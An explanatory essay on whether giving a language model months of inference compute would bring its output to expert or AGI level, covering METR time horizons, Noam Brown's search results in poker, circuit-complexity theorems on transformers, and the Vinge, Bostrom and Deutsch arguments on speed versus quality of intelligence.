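# Whether far more inference time would unlock a language model's capabilities, or a different kind of system is needed

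## What the question asks, and how inference time is spent

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training a model takes months of computation, and each use of the finished model takes a little more, usually a few seconds' or minutes' worth. The computation used to run the finished model is called inference compute, or test-time compute.

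Suppose a chatbot were given one hard request, such as proving an open conjecture or writing an operating system from scratch, and computed for months before anyone looked at the answer. Would the output be as good as the work of a human expert on the same task? And could the chatbot reach that level in most intellectual work, an ability that is roughly what researchers mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI)?

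Some researchers think that today's models already have much of the ability needed, but that short running times hide it. Others think language models lack something that no amount of running time can supply, such as lasting learning. A third view is that training determines how much time a model can use, so three months could be productive for one model and wasted on another. The answer may also differ between the ChatGPT of 2022 and the models of late 2026.

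### What happens when a model runs

A model's behavior depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Training software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next piece with the piece that follows, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct piece a little more probable. Later stages of training reward whole answers that people or automatic checks rate as good. After training, the developer normally does not change the weights. A model is called frozen if its weights do not change while it works on a task, and the chatbots most people use are frozen.

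A language model writes text in tokens, each often a word or part of one; in English, four tokens make about three words. To write a token, the model passes the text so far through its network once and computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much reasoning it can do in a single pass. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to use more tokens, writing down intermediate results and reading them back. This intermediate text is called the chain of thought.

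A model can also take only a limited amount of text into account at once. This limit is called the context window, and for a frozen model the window is the only working memory. Anything the model finds out during a run has to be kept there or in a file that the model can load back into it.

The ChatGPT of 2022 had almost no way to use three months of inference time. It wrote a reply, produced a marker that ended the reply, and sat idle until the user typed again. Asking it to reason step by step might stretch a few sentences into a few paragraphs. Its context window held roughly 4,000 tokens, so even if someone had blocked the end marker and forced it to keep writing at 50 tokens a second, the window would have filled in 80 seconds, and the start of the task would then have dropped out of the window. It also had no tools for checking what it had written.

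### Ways to spend more compute

The most direct way to use more inference time is to have the model write a longer chain of thought. A reasoning model is trained to write out long working before its answer, using reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that turn out well. In its working, the model may try an approach, run into a contradiction and go back. This is a form of serial scaling, because all of the extra compute goes into a single sequence of text in which each step can build on the steps before it.

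Users can also run the same request many times, which is called parallel scaling. The software picks tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. A majority vote is sometimes enough to choose among them. Otherwise, users need a verifier, which is anything that judges whether an answer is right, such as a test suite, a proof checker, or another model. Parallel scaling helps only when at least one attempt is right and the vote or verifier selects it.

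In revision, the model reads its own draft, perhaps along with an error message or a critique from a second model, and writes a better one. In search, software has the model generate several possible next steps for a half-finished answer, scores them, drops the weak ones and uses the remaining inference time to develop the others, much as a chess program explores moves from a position.

Long runs need more machinery. The software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions to continue is a scaffold, and people usually call the combination of model and scaffold an agent. The loop is simple:

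1. The model writes a request, for instance a command to run a program.
2. The scaffold carries it out and pastes the result into the context window.
3. The model reads the result and writes its next request.
4. When the window is nearly full, the scaffold replaces the older text with a summary, usually one that the model itself has written, and the run goes on.

Without compaction (step 4), no run could last longer than a single context window. But compaction loses any detail that the summary omits, unless the model saved it in a file. How well summaries and notes can replace real learning is a separate dispute. Finally, a scaffold can coordinate several copies of the model. One agent divides the task, gives the parts to other copies and combines their results, so the work is partly serial and partly parallel.

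### Ninety days in tokens

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second without a break. It would produce 4.32 million tokens a day and 388.8 million in 90 days. That is around 290 million words, or about five hundred times the length of *War and Peace*. The run would fill a context window of a million tokens about 389 times, so for nearly all of the three months the model would work from summaries, and summaries of summaries.

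At 20 dollars per million output tokens, the 90 days of output cost about 7,800 dollars, less than many professionals earn in that time. Rereading can cost much more. Every time a tool returns a result, the model has to reread the text so far, and providers charge for this, usually at a discount for stored text. If the model calls a tool after every 2,000 tokens, with an average of half a million tokens in the window, it makes 194,400 calls and rereads about 97 billion tokens. At an assumed 50 cents per million, that adds about 48,600 dollars, roughly six times the cost of the output. A scaffold that compacts the text earlier would reduce this cost, but the model would forget more.

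A thousand copies working in parallel for the 90 days would write 389 billion tokens, for about 7.8 million dollars, not counting the cost of re-reading. Or they could write the original 389 million in two hours and ten minutes. Each copy would then write about 389,000 tokens, which easily fits in one window, so no compaction is needed. But no copy would have thought for longer than two hours and ten minutes. This makes no difference if the work is a search through a million separate candidates. If the tenth step depends on the result of the ninth, the extra copies would be mostly idle. "Months of compute" can therefore mean months of consecutive thinking or the same amount of compute split among parallel copies, and evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

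### What would count as AGI-level output

"Human-level" is too vague to test, partly because people also do better with more time. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) proposed including time in the definition. If t stands for an amount of time, a t-AGI is a system that does better than most experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert gets time t per task. A one-second AGI has to beat them at quick trivia and at recognizing objects in pictures. A one-hour AGI also has to beat them at exams, short articles and most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup, writing a large piece of software and making new scientific discoveries. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI would beat experts at basically everything, because even much longer projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, can almost always be broken into parts that don't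 require an overview of the whole. If that is right, running a thousand copies of a system in parallel is more useful than it seems. Ngo judged the systems of 2023 to be one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

The definition limits the human's time but not the machine's. Ngo, who proposed it, expected this to matter rarely, because the obstacle is usually whether a system can do a task at all, and one that can will need only a tiny part of the world's computing power. A critic who commented on the post in 2023 also doubted that running time was what held models back, arguing that if GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could not answer a specialist's question about string theory in five minutes, it probably could not answer it in 1,000 years either.

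The t-AGI scale makes the thought experiment more exact. The weights stay fixed, B is the compute the system may spend on each task, and t(B) is the longest human working time for which the system still counts as a t-AGI. The question is whether t(B) keeps growing as B grows or levels off, and if it levels off, where. Another commenter objected to the scale because some things take people much longer than a year, such as becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch. A system that matched every existing profession but could not learn a new one would still leave something for humans to do.

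Nobody has measured t-AGI directly. The closest thing in wide use is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, credit Ngo's proposal as a forerunner. They paid skilled people to do software and research-engineering tasks and timed them, had AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each agent's results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t is

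p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, h came out at around 50 minutes.

METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labor that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. The hours measure how long the work takes a human, and an agent often finishes a two-hour task several times faster. METR warns against taking the horizon for the time an AI can work unattended. Because the labor must be serial, a thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who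 remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

A one-week horizon is thus a much weaker claim than a one-week AGI. The agent has to pass only half of the tasks of that length, whereas Ngo's definition requires it to outdo most experts. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most have clear criteria that a program can score. The human whose time sets a task's length resembles a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, uses a comparison somewhat closer to Ngo's. It takes the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers, some of whom also failed, and finds that this length doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Equal ratios on METR's scale also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty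 for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the data for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

By November 2026 the horizon had reached about a human work week for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to new METR measurements reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The models' breadth lags behind. In the same round of tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, though the newest models were "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier were clearly below it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research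 group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own daily work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the group's standard for its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolated METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Today's best models can probably do week-long tasks that have a clean score, but are probably well short of one-week AGIs.

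METR's trend alone also provides little evidence about the thought experiment. Each point is a different model, and the line rises because developers keep training new ones. To measure the effect of time alone, one would have to test a single model with different time budgets.

### A weak ability or an absent one

Soon after ChatGPT's release, two commenters on an online forum argued about whether it was already an AGI. One thought it was, arguing that it could do everything a person can do in text, only badly. The other expected even an infant AGI to manage something like open-heart surgery in a realistic hospital, and thought ChatGPT showed some, but not all, of the kinds of thinking this would take. The skeptic then asked what missing capability would have shown that ChatGPT was "not an AGI" rather than "an incredibly stupid AGI".

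The first commenter said the answer would have been serious trouble with a particular kind of reasoning, even though the training data contained plenty of it. The example was the LSTM, an older kind of neural network that has great difficulty with languages whose phrases nest inside one another, however large its developers make it. Transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, make mistakes with these languages but can handle them.

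The two commenters never agreed on what AGI means, but the distinction between a weak ability and an absent one is useful even without an agreed definition. If an ability is weak, more attempts, longer working or a second look can raise its low success rate, but if it is absent, the failure rate stays the same however much inference time is used. Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, thought ChatGPT and similar systems lacked the ability for human-level general intelligence. He granted that they were brilliant in some ways, but thought they were "barking up the wrong tree" as a route to it.

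It can be hard to tell whether a model can't do a task or just needs more attempts. METR ran its agents six times on each task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help with the mixed third. But a model that would succeed once in a hundred tries would probably fail all six, just like a model that can't do the task, so telling them apart would take far more attempts.

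### Where more compute ends and a different system begins

If a model fails at a task in an hour and a modified version succeeds in a month, the success may be due to the modification rather than the extra time. Such modifications range from small to large.

| What changes | Example | The weights |
|---|---|---|
| Running time only | A longer chain of thought, or a thousand samples | Stay the same |
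| Scaffold | Code execution, web search, saved notes, compaction | Stay the same |
| Further training | Reinforcement learning that turns a chat model into a reasoning model | Change before the task |
| Continual learning | Updates to the weights from the run itself | Change during the task |
| Architecture | A network with a different kind of memory, or a program on other principles | Give way to a new design |

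The clearest way to distinguish more compute from a different kind of system is by whether the model's weights change. An improvement counts as a result of more compute only if the weights stay frozen. A model that learns continually, meaning that it keeps making lasting improvements from experience after its main training has ended, is therefore a different system, even if its architecture stays the same.

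Scaffolds are hard to classify as either more inference time or a different kind of system. Compaction and an instruction to keep going only help the model use the extra time, but a proof checker or a search engine adds something that the weights do not contain. Still, people use computers too, and METR generally gives its human testers the same tools as the agents, so it seems fair to allow tools as long as one states which tools were used.

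METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision of its measurements, gives a rough indication of how much the scaffold matters. METR moved its tests from one software framework to another and ran five models on the same tasks in both. The horizon of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 9.2 minutes in the old framework to 6.0 in the new one, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. No model changed by much more than a factor of one and a half, and most of the differences could be noise. By comparison, the horizon grew about ninetyfold, from 3.5 minutes to 320, between the GPT-4 of March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 of November 2025. This suggests that most of the gain in those years came with new weights. But neither framework was designed to keep a model working for months, so the comparison sets no upper limit on what a better scaffold could do.

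Further training makes the question harder to answer because it often changes how well a model uses time. Reasoning models write long chains of thought because their developers rewarded the answers those chains produced. When such a model improves with a larger budget, the extra tokens are strictly inference compute, but the model learned to use them well through training. Someone who says that the ChatGPT of 2022 "only needed more time" is making a claim about time alone if they mean the same weights with a longer run, but not if they mean a successor that a developer has trained to use the longer run well.

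## The case that time is what the model lacks

Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, argued before reasoning models existed that developers gave their systems too little time to think. The strongest form of the argument is that a current model already has most of the general ability it needs, and that its work falls short of an expert's mainly because it gets minutes to do the work while the expert gets months. Brown's own position is more careful, and he names tasks on which he expects extra time won't help at all. But he thinks nobody knows how capable today's models are, because nobody has run one for long enough to find out.

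### What search added in poker and Go

Brown came to this view through poker. As a graduate student he built programs for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a game with about 2.5 billion different hands in its last betting round alone. His programs couldn't work out a strategy for each hand, so they sorted similar hands into buckets and played every hand in a bucket the same way. More buckets made a stronger program, much as more weights make a stronger neural network. Research groups played their programs against one another every year, and Brown's grew from 5,000 buckets to 30,000 and then 90,000.

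In 2015 Brown's poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands, according to his lecture slides, *RL for LLMs*. The big blind is a forced bet that serves as the unit of stakes. Claudico had trained for about two months on a thousand processors, but it acted instantly during play. The professionals stopped to think in difficult spots, sometimes for five seconds and sometimes for a minute.

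After the match, Brown worked out how much Claudico would have gained from search, which computes a better strategy for the current hand while it is being played. He told the podcast No Priors in 2023 that the gain equaled that of making the model and its training 100,000 times larger. He had managed a factor of about 100 in three years of doctoral work, so at that pace the same gain would have taken seven and a half years. Search helps this much because it applies all its computation to the situation that has arisen, while a strategy prepared in advance has to spread its computation over every situation that might arise.

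Brown spent the next year scaling up search. In January 2017 his program Libratus beat four of the world's top poker players over 120,000 hands, as MIT Technology Review's *Noam Brown* recounts. A later program for six-player games searched only a few moves ahead and cost less than 150 dollars to train. Search also helped in Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero was superhuman with it but much weaker without it. Brown and his colleagues also trained networks on large collections of human chess and Go games. These networks did no planning and stayed below expert level.

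Thinking time can therefore help far more than size. But the poker results are weaker evidence about what happens when someone leaves a fixed system running for longer. Claudico would have played no better with a year for each hand, because it had no procedure for using the time. Brown had to add one, and he describes the six-player result as an algorithmic breakthrough that would have been possible twenty years earlier. Libratus also had a component that reviewed each day's hands for weaknesses that opponents might exploit, which is closer to learning than to longer thinking. The factor of 100,000 may also be special to poker, where exact rules and a final score let a program work out the best line of play. Brown's slides plot the benefit of planning for a medium-sized poker game.

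### From games to language models

Brown was still looking for the equivalent in language models in February 2023, when he worked at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), he said that the methods for poker and Go had been specific to their domains, and that a truly general way to use extra computation at inference time could "unlock a lot of potential". His reasoning was partly about money. He guessed that the largest models of the day cost about 50 million dollars to train, and thought developers might raise that a hundredfold before it stopped being realistic. An answer cost about a penny, so raising that to ten dollars would be a thousandfold increase, and still not much to pay for the solution to a hard problem.

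The general methods available then were crude. Majority voting raised the score of Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of competition problems, but the gain leveled off before 100 samples. Reasoning models used the compute better. According to Brown, OpenAI's first one, o1, worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, while scaffolds now keep models working for days or weeks. But each step involved a new model or a new scaffold, so this series, like METR's trend, doesn't isolate the effect of time.

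A common objection is that long reasoning helps only where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown replied by pointing to Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. No simple test separates a good report from a mediocre one, yet users can tell the difference and find the tool useful. His example is a fair answer to the claim that reasoning models can't do such work at all, but it leaves open whether a report would keep getting better over three months.

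### A plateau too far away to measure

The obvious way to find a model's full ability is to give it more time until its score stops rising. Brown said in No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026) that this used to be easy, because GPT-3, the model family from which ChatGPT grew, could do little more with $10 million of compute than with $1. He said that GPT-5.5, a recent OpenAI model at the time of the interview, could work productively for weeks on some benchmarks, given a reasonable scaffold, before its performance leveled off. The podcast's summary describes the plateau as "weeks or months away".

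Testing a model that far is expensive, and the result soon goes out of date. OpenAI releases a new model every two or three months, and Brown estimates that each release cuts the cost of a given hard result by a factor of 10 to 100, so there is little reason to spend heavily on finding the old model's limits. Testing is also slow, because the only way to be sure what a model can do in a month is to run it for a month. When OpenAI introduced a command that lets a model pursue a goal unattended, users took more than a week to realize how useful it was, because some of the tasks they gave it took that long to finish.

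Benchmark tables usually give one score per model, so they don't show how performance changes with inference time. GPT-5.5 scored only a few points above GPT-5.4 on some tests, and early reactions were skeptical, but GPT-5.4 had run for much longer at its highest setting. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Brown proposed plotting performance against compute instead. Evaluators could then measure how performance rises up to a budget they can afford and extrapolate beyond it. He is especially worried about tests for dangerous capabilities, which are typically run with less than $100 of inference, when a hostile state could easily spend $10 million.

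The claim is plausible, but nobody has made some of the measurements it rests on, and performance could still plateau soon. Brown cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which models were still improving at 100 million tokens, about a quarter of what one model would write in the 90-day run. When asked whether he had tried an unlimited budget, he said he hadn't yet set up a model to run for weeks. He expected GPT-5.5, if left to work alone, to write a program that solves the last betting round of poker, but he did not think a month would be enough for it to write a complete poker solver. Brown's employer sells inference compute, which gives him a financial interest in the thesis, though many of his examples count against it.

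Brown's main example of hidden ability is a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an internal OpenAI model disproved in 2026. Other people then got the public GPT-5.5 to reach the disproof with some steering, and he thinks a general-purpose scaffold could have found it without help for $1,000 to $100,000. But the people steering GPT-5.5 already knew that the conjecture was false, which is a considerable hint.

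### How long people take

People can fail to solve a hard problem in a minute but solve it in a year. Nobody concludes from the first minute that they lack general intelligence, so it would be odd to conclude that about a model after ten minutes. Brown guesses that a smart person who thought about an unfamiliar game for three weeks could do pretty well against an opponent who had mastered it, because the thinking would partly make up for the missing intuition.

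His favorite example is the novel. In 2017 he said, with more than 90% confidence, that no AI would write a thought-provoking novel within ten years. By 2026 he doubted that prediction would hold. In The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, he said that models could probably already write thought-provoking short stories, and that the main difficulty with a novel was its length. A novel runs to at least 100,000 tokens, and a good one might take a human author more than a year. He thought existing models could probably write one with the right scaffold, but he would want to see it done with a light scaffold before calling it AGI.

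The comparison is a good reason not to judge a model by its quick answers, but it doesn't show that a frozen model would use a year as well as a person would. A person who works on a problem for a year ends it with new skills and memories, while a frozen model ends it with only the text it has kept. Brown argues that humans today can do far more than humans of fifty thousand years ago because billions of people have built on one another's knowledge, whereas today's models exist for one short context window and then disappear. He expects large groups of AI agents to eventually accumulate knowledge in the same way. Besides time, the agents would need somewhere to keep what they learned and a way to build on it.

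Extra time does not help every mind. Brown says a pigeon could think about chess for a thousand years without getting any better at it, and he thinks training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to reason would have achieved almost nothing. His view therefore requires that models crossed some threshold of ability between GPT-2 and the reasoning models.

### What a transformer can compute in a single pass

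The comparison with people would fail if the design of language models ruled out long reasoning. Theorists who have studied this question start from the fixed number of layers in a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. A longer input doesn't add layers, so the model takes the same number of consecutive steps to produce the next token whether the question is ten words or ten pages long.

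Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what follows from this, using circuits as the yardstick. A circuit is a network of simple logical operations, called gates, with no loops. Its depth is the longest path from an input to the output, so it measures how many operations have to happen one after another. The class TC0 (pronounced "T-C-zero") contains the problems that circuits can solve under these conditions:

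- The depth stays the same however long the input is.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³.
- The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, and a gate can have any number of inputs.

A transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can only solve problems in TC0, the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size that can include majority gates. To prove this, theorists replace each part of each layer with a small circuit and join the circuits together. The circuits need majority gates because each layer averages over many tokens. The combined circuit has a fixed depth because the transformer has a fixed number of layers. The proof assumes that the number of digits in the network's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

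The class P is the usual formal stand-in for "problems a computer can solve in reasonable time". It contains the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can answer in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in P. Theorists believe P is much larger, but nobody has proved it, so results about what a single pass can't do usually depend on an unproved assumption of this kind.

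A simple puzzle shows the difference that consecutive steps make. Five boxes in a row hold the letters A to E, and each instruction swaps the contents of two boxes:

1. Start with ABCDE.
2. Swap boxes 1 and 3, which gives CBADE.
3. Swap boxes 2 and 5, which gives CEADB.
4. Swap boxes 1 and 2, which gives ECADB.
5. Swap boxes 3 and 4, which gives ECDAB.

A person with a pencil can follow a list of any length this way. A model that has to answer at once must process the whole list within its layers. It could save steps by combining neighboring swaps into pairs, pairs into fours and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, while the number of layers is fixed. With five or more boxes, no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length, assuming that TC0 is as limited as theorists believe.

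### What intermediate steps add

The difficulty disappears if the model may write intermediate results. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* for every problem that a finite-state machine can solve. A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. It can solve the puzzle because five letters have only 120 possible arrangements.

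In their construction, the model writes one token for the current state after each swap. To produce the next token, it needs the state it has just written and the next swap on the list. Attention, which lets the network look up earlier tokens, retrieves the swap. The rest of the network then finds the new state in what is effectively a table of 1,200 entries, one for each combination of 120 arrangements and 10 possible swaps. Each token takes the same amount of work, however long the list is. At 50 tokens a second, a list of 100,000 swaps would take a little over half an hour.

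The same idea works for a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The transformer can't store the tape, so each token it writes records what the machine changed at that step and which way it moved. To find out what a square of the tape now contains, the model looks up the latest record for that square. Each step of the machine takes one token, apart from a few extra to write the answer. Merrill and Sabharwal write CoT(t(n)) for the problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) intermediate tokens, and show that

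TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

The left half means t(n) tokens are enough for anything a Turing machine can do in t(n) steps. The right half means the transformer can do no more than a Turing machine with about t(n) squares of memory. A Turing machine can also imitate the transformer in roughly t(n)² + n² steps, so a transformer with polynomially many intermediate tokens can solve only problems in P. By the left half, such transformers can solve every problem in P, so they solve exactly the problems in that class.

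| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve | Time for n = 1,000 at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | None |
| About log n | Little more; Merrill and Sabharwal know of no specific problem where this helps | 0.2 seconds |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, such as the swap puzzle | 20 seconds |
| About n² | Also whether one-way roads connect two points on a map | 5.6 hours |
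| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | 231 days for n³ |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from somewhat different assumptions. In its setting, polynomially many steps are enough to solve any problem in P/poly, a class that includes P and allows a different circuit for each input length.

Tests of early models fit the theory. Merrill and Sabharwal cite experiments in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed at problems of this kind, and others in which GPT-4 did worse as the chain of dependent steps grew longer. The lack of intermediate steps limits models on such problems, and more inference time can in principle remove that limit without changing the architecture.

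### What the theorems leave open

The theorems answer the objection that a transformer is too shallow for long reasoning, but they do little to show that any particular model would use three months well. They prove that suitable weights exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal stress that whether training finds those weights is a separate question. Only the negative results carry over directly to trained models, because training can't produce an ability that no weights allow. Kolaitis and Sengupta still describe relating this theory to the behavior of trained models as a central challenge.

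The ability to solve every problem in P is also less impressive than it sounds, because a cheap microprocessor with enough memory can do the same if someone supplies the right program. The theorems apply equally to GPT-2 and GPT-5.5, since both are transformers, but Brown's argument depends on the difference between them.

The constructed networks also never make a mistake. A real model that got each swap right 99.99% of the time and didn't check its work would have about one chance in 22,000 of getting through 100,000 swaps without an error. The proofs assume that the network can always read its whole chain of thought, but a real context window would fill up many times in three months. The negative results are hard to apply to a particular model too, because they concern inputs of unlimited length. A network with a hundred layers might be able to do the 20 rounds that a million swaps require,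 if its training had led it to combine the swaps that way.

Polynomial time can be impractically long, too. At 50 tokens a second, a model could take n² steps in 90 days on an input of almost 20,000 tokens, but it could take n³ steps only on an input of about 730 tokens or fewer. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for polynomially many steps is likely to be intractable in practice.

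The biggest gap is that these theorems apply only to problems with a definite right answer for every input. Nobody has defined a correct answer for "write a novel worth reading" or "find a promising research question", so these tasks are neither in P nor outside it. The theorems don't show whether more steps would help with such tasks, which are a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

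### Following a method and finding one

Brown puts tasks on a scale by how much they gain from extra time. At one end is remembering a fact. A person who doesn't know when Abraham Lincoln was born, and can't look it up, won't know after a week of thought, and a model gains little beyond the first few moments. At the other end is sudoku, which a program could eventually solve by filling in the blanks at random, checking the result and trying again. But a puzzle with 51 blanks has about 10^48 ways to fill them, so random guessing would have almost no chance of solving it in three months. Extra time helps only if the guesses are good, and in a language model good guesses come from training.

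Francois Chaubard, who interviewed Brown in 2026, objected that a model trained only on examples of bubble sort would never arrive at merge sort, however long it ran. Bubble sort sorts a list slowly by repeatedly swapping neighbors, while merge sort is much faster and works by splitting the list, sorting the halves and merging them. Brown agreed about such a model, and said this was why developers train on varied data. He added that as long as a model has some chance of finding merge sort, the discovery is easy to recognize, because the list gets sorted far more quickly. He also accepted that undirected guessing takes far too long and that a model needs some way to tell which directions are promising.

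The theorems don't settle this disagreement, since a transformer that can carry out merge sort step by step may still never come up with it. Brown found a similar difference between improving an algorithm and inventing one when he worked with models on poker programs. Recent models made the algorithms from his doctoral work run about a thousand times faster. When he then asked for a better algorithm than any published one, the model couldn't produce it, even with a lot of time and after reading the existing research. He thinks a more elaborate scaffold might eventually have succeeded, but the improvement he describes on this kind of task came with each new release.

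## The case that a different kind of system is needed

Brown's example of a pigeon that could think about chess for a thousand years without getting any better has a precursor in Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight. Critics of language models compare them to the dog. They accept that more time multiplies whatever a system can already do, but they think today's models lack at least one ability that general intelligence requires, and that more time would not supply it.

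### A dog's mind at high speed

Vinge thought most people who speculated about superintelligence pictured a human mind running faster, which he called weak superhumanity. He took even that seriously, since a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers could probably trick them into opening the door. But he thought strong superhumanity would take more than speed, and he used the example of a dog's mind run at high speed to show why. He added in parentheses that the dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first. Training a chat model to reason is a rewiring of this sort, because it changes the weights.

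In a list of questions and answers about enhancing humans through technology, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) wrote that a dog's brain would not equal a human intellect at any speed, and that some kinds of smartness might be just as far out of reach for very fast human brains. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarized in the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, turns this point into a distinction between a speed superintelligence, which does what a person does, only faster, and a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. The book also describes a collective superintelligence, a large group of smaller minds that does best on work that splits into parts.

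In these terms, a three-month run adds speed and a thousand copies form a collective, but neither adds quality directly. Bostrom thought a fast mind could still add quality indirectly by eventually designing a better mind, but that mind would be a different system.

Bostrom (1997) had earlier tried to get around the dog problem in *Genius dogs*, a mailing-list post. He proposed training twenty poodles to carry out the basic operations of a Turing machine, with colored lights as input and paw pushes as output. He would then copy their brains into an enormously fast computer and have them read instructions from a virtual tape. The majority's answer would be the output, and any dog that disagreed would get a virtual electric shock. If the tape held a program for general intelligence, the twenty dogs together would perform at genius level. Anders Sandberg (1997) replied the next day, in *Re: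 Genius dogs*, that an uploaded dog "will remain a dog" even if it lives for millennia, because speed lets a mind solve more problems in a given period but doesn't make its solutions any better.

Both could be right, because Bostrom's dogs only carry out the steps, while the intelligence comes from the program on the tape. Majority voting corrects the dogs' mistakes, but it can't make up for a missing program. The theorems about transformers have the same limitation, since they assume suitable weights.

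A similar argument applies to people. In an online discussion of OpenAI's o1, one participant argued that if a strong researcher needs a month for a problem, a weaker one who has failed at it for 20 years is unlikely to solve it in 40. A person who thinks at one token per second for eight hours every day would need 37 years to match the 389 million tokens of the 90-day run. By this argument, most problems within a model's ability would be solved well before the three months were over. Another participant replied that nobody has thought about a problem for a thousand years, so human experience can't show where the gains from more thinking stop.

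### Deutsch's threshold

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, thinks the dog and the human differ in their programs. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*, he argued that a brain can run any program a computer can, limited only by speed and memory, and that technology can extend both. He also calls people universal explainers, meaning they can understand anything that anyone can understand. He concludes that no alien or machine could have concepts that we are unable to understand in the way apes are unable to understand quantum mechanics.

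The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, offered a cat as a counterexample. The cat works out that a door will open if it jumps onto the handle, tries it, and succeeds, which looks like a small piece of science. Deutsch attributed this to a sophisticated program in the cat's genes for dealing with surroundings it has never seen. He said the next cat would run the same program and do the same thing, whereas people can tell stories and form explanations. He thought even an ape could have a fully human mind if someone transferred the human program into its brain, neuron by neuron.

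In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch expects AI to arrive in a "jump to universality" from something much less powerful (quoted in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*). He does not think chatbots would make that jump by becoming better at imitating people.

Deutsch's theory could support either side, depending on whether a model is above the threshold. A model below it would explain nothing new, whether it ran for three months or three thousand years. A model above it would lack only speed and memory, both of which money can buy, and Brown would be right that its owners had not run it for long enough. By Deutsch's standard, a critic who thinks that models lack only a lasting memory is describing a hardware limitation.

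It is hard to tell which side of the threshold a model is on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a test involving a future GPT-8. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch responded that nobody can test for AGI the way one tests software. He said we know that people are general intelligences from their histories, above all from how they choose what to care about. By that standard, even a famous proof by a model is weak evidence of general intelligence if someone else chose the problem.

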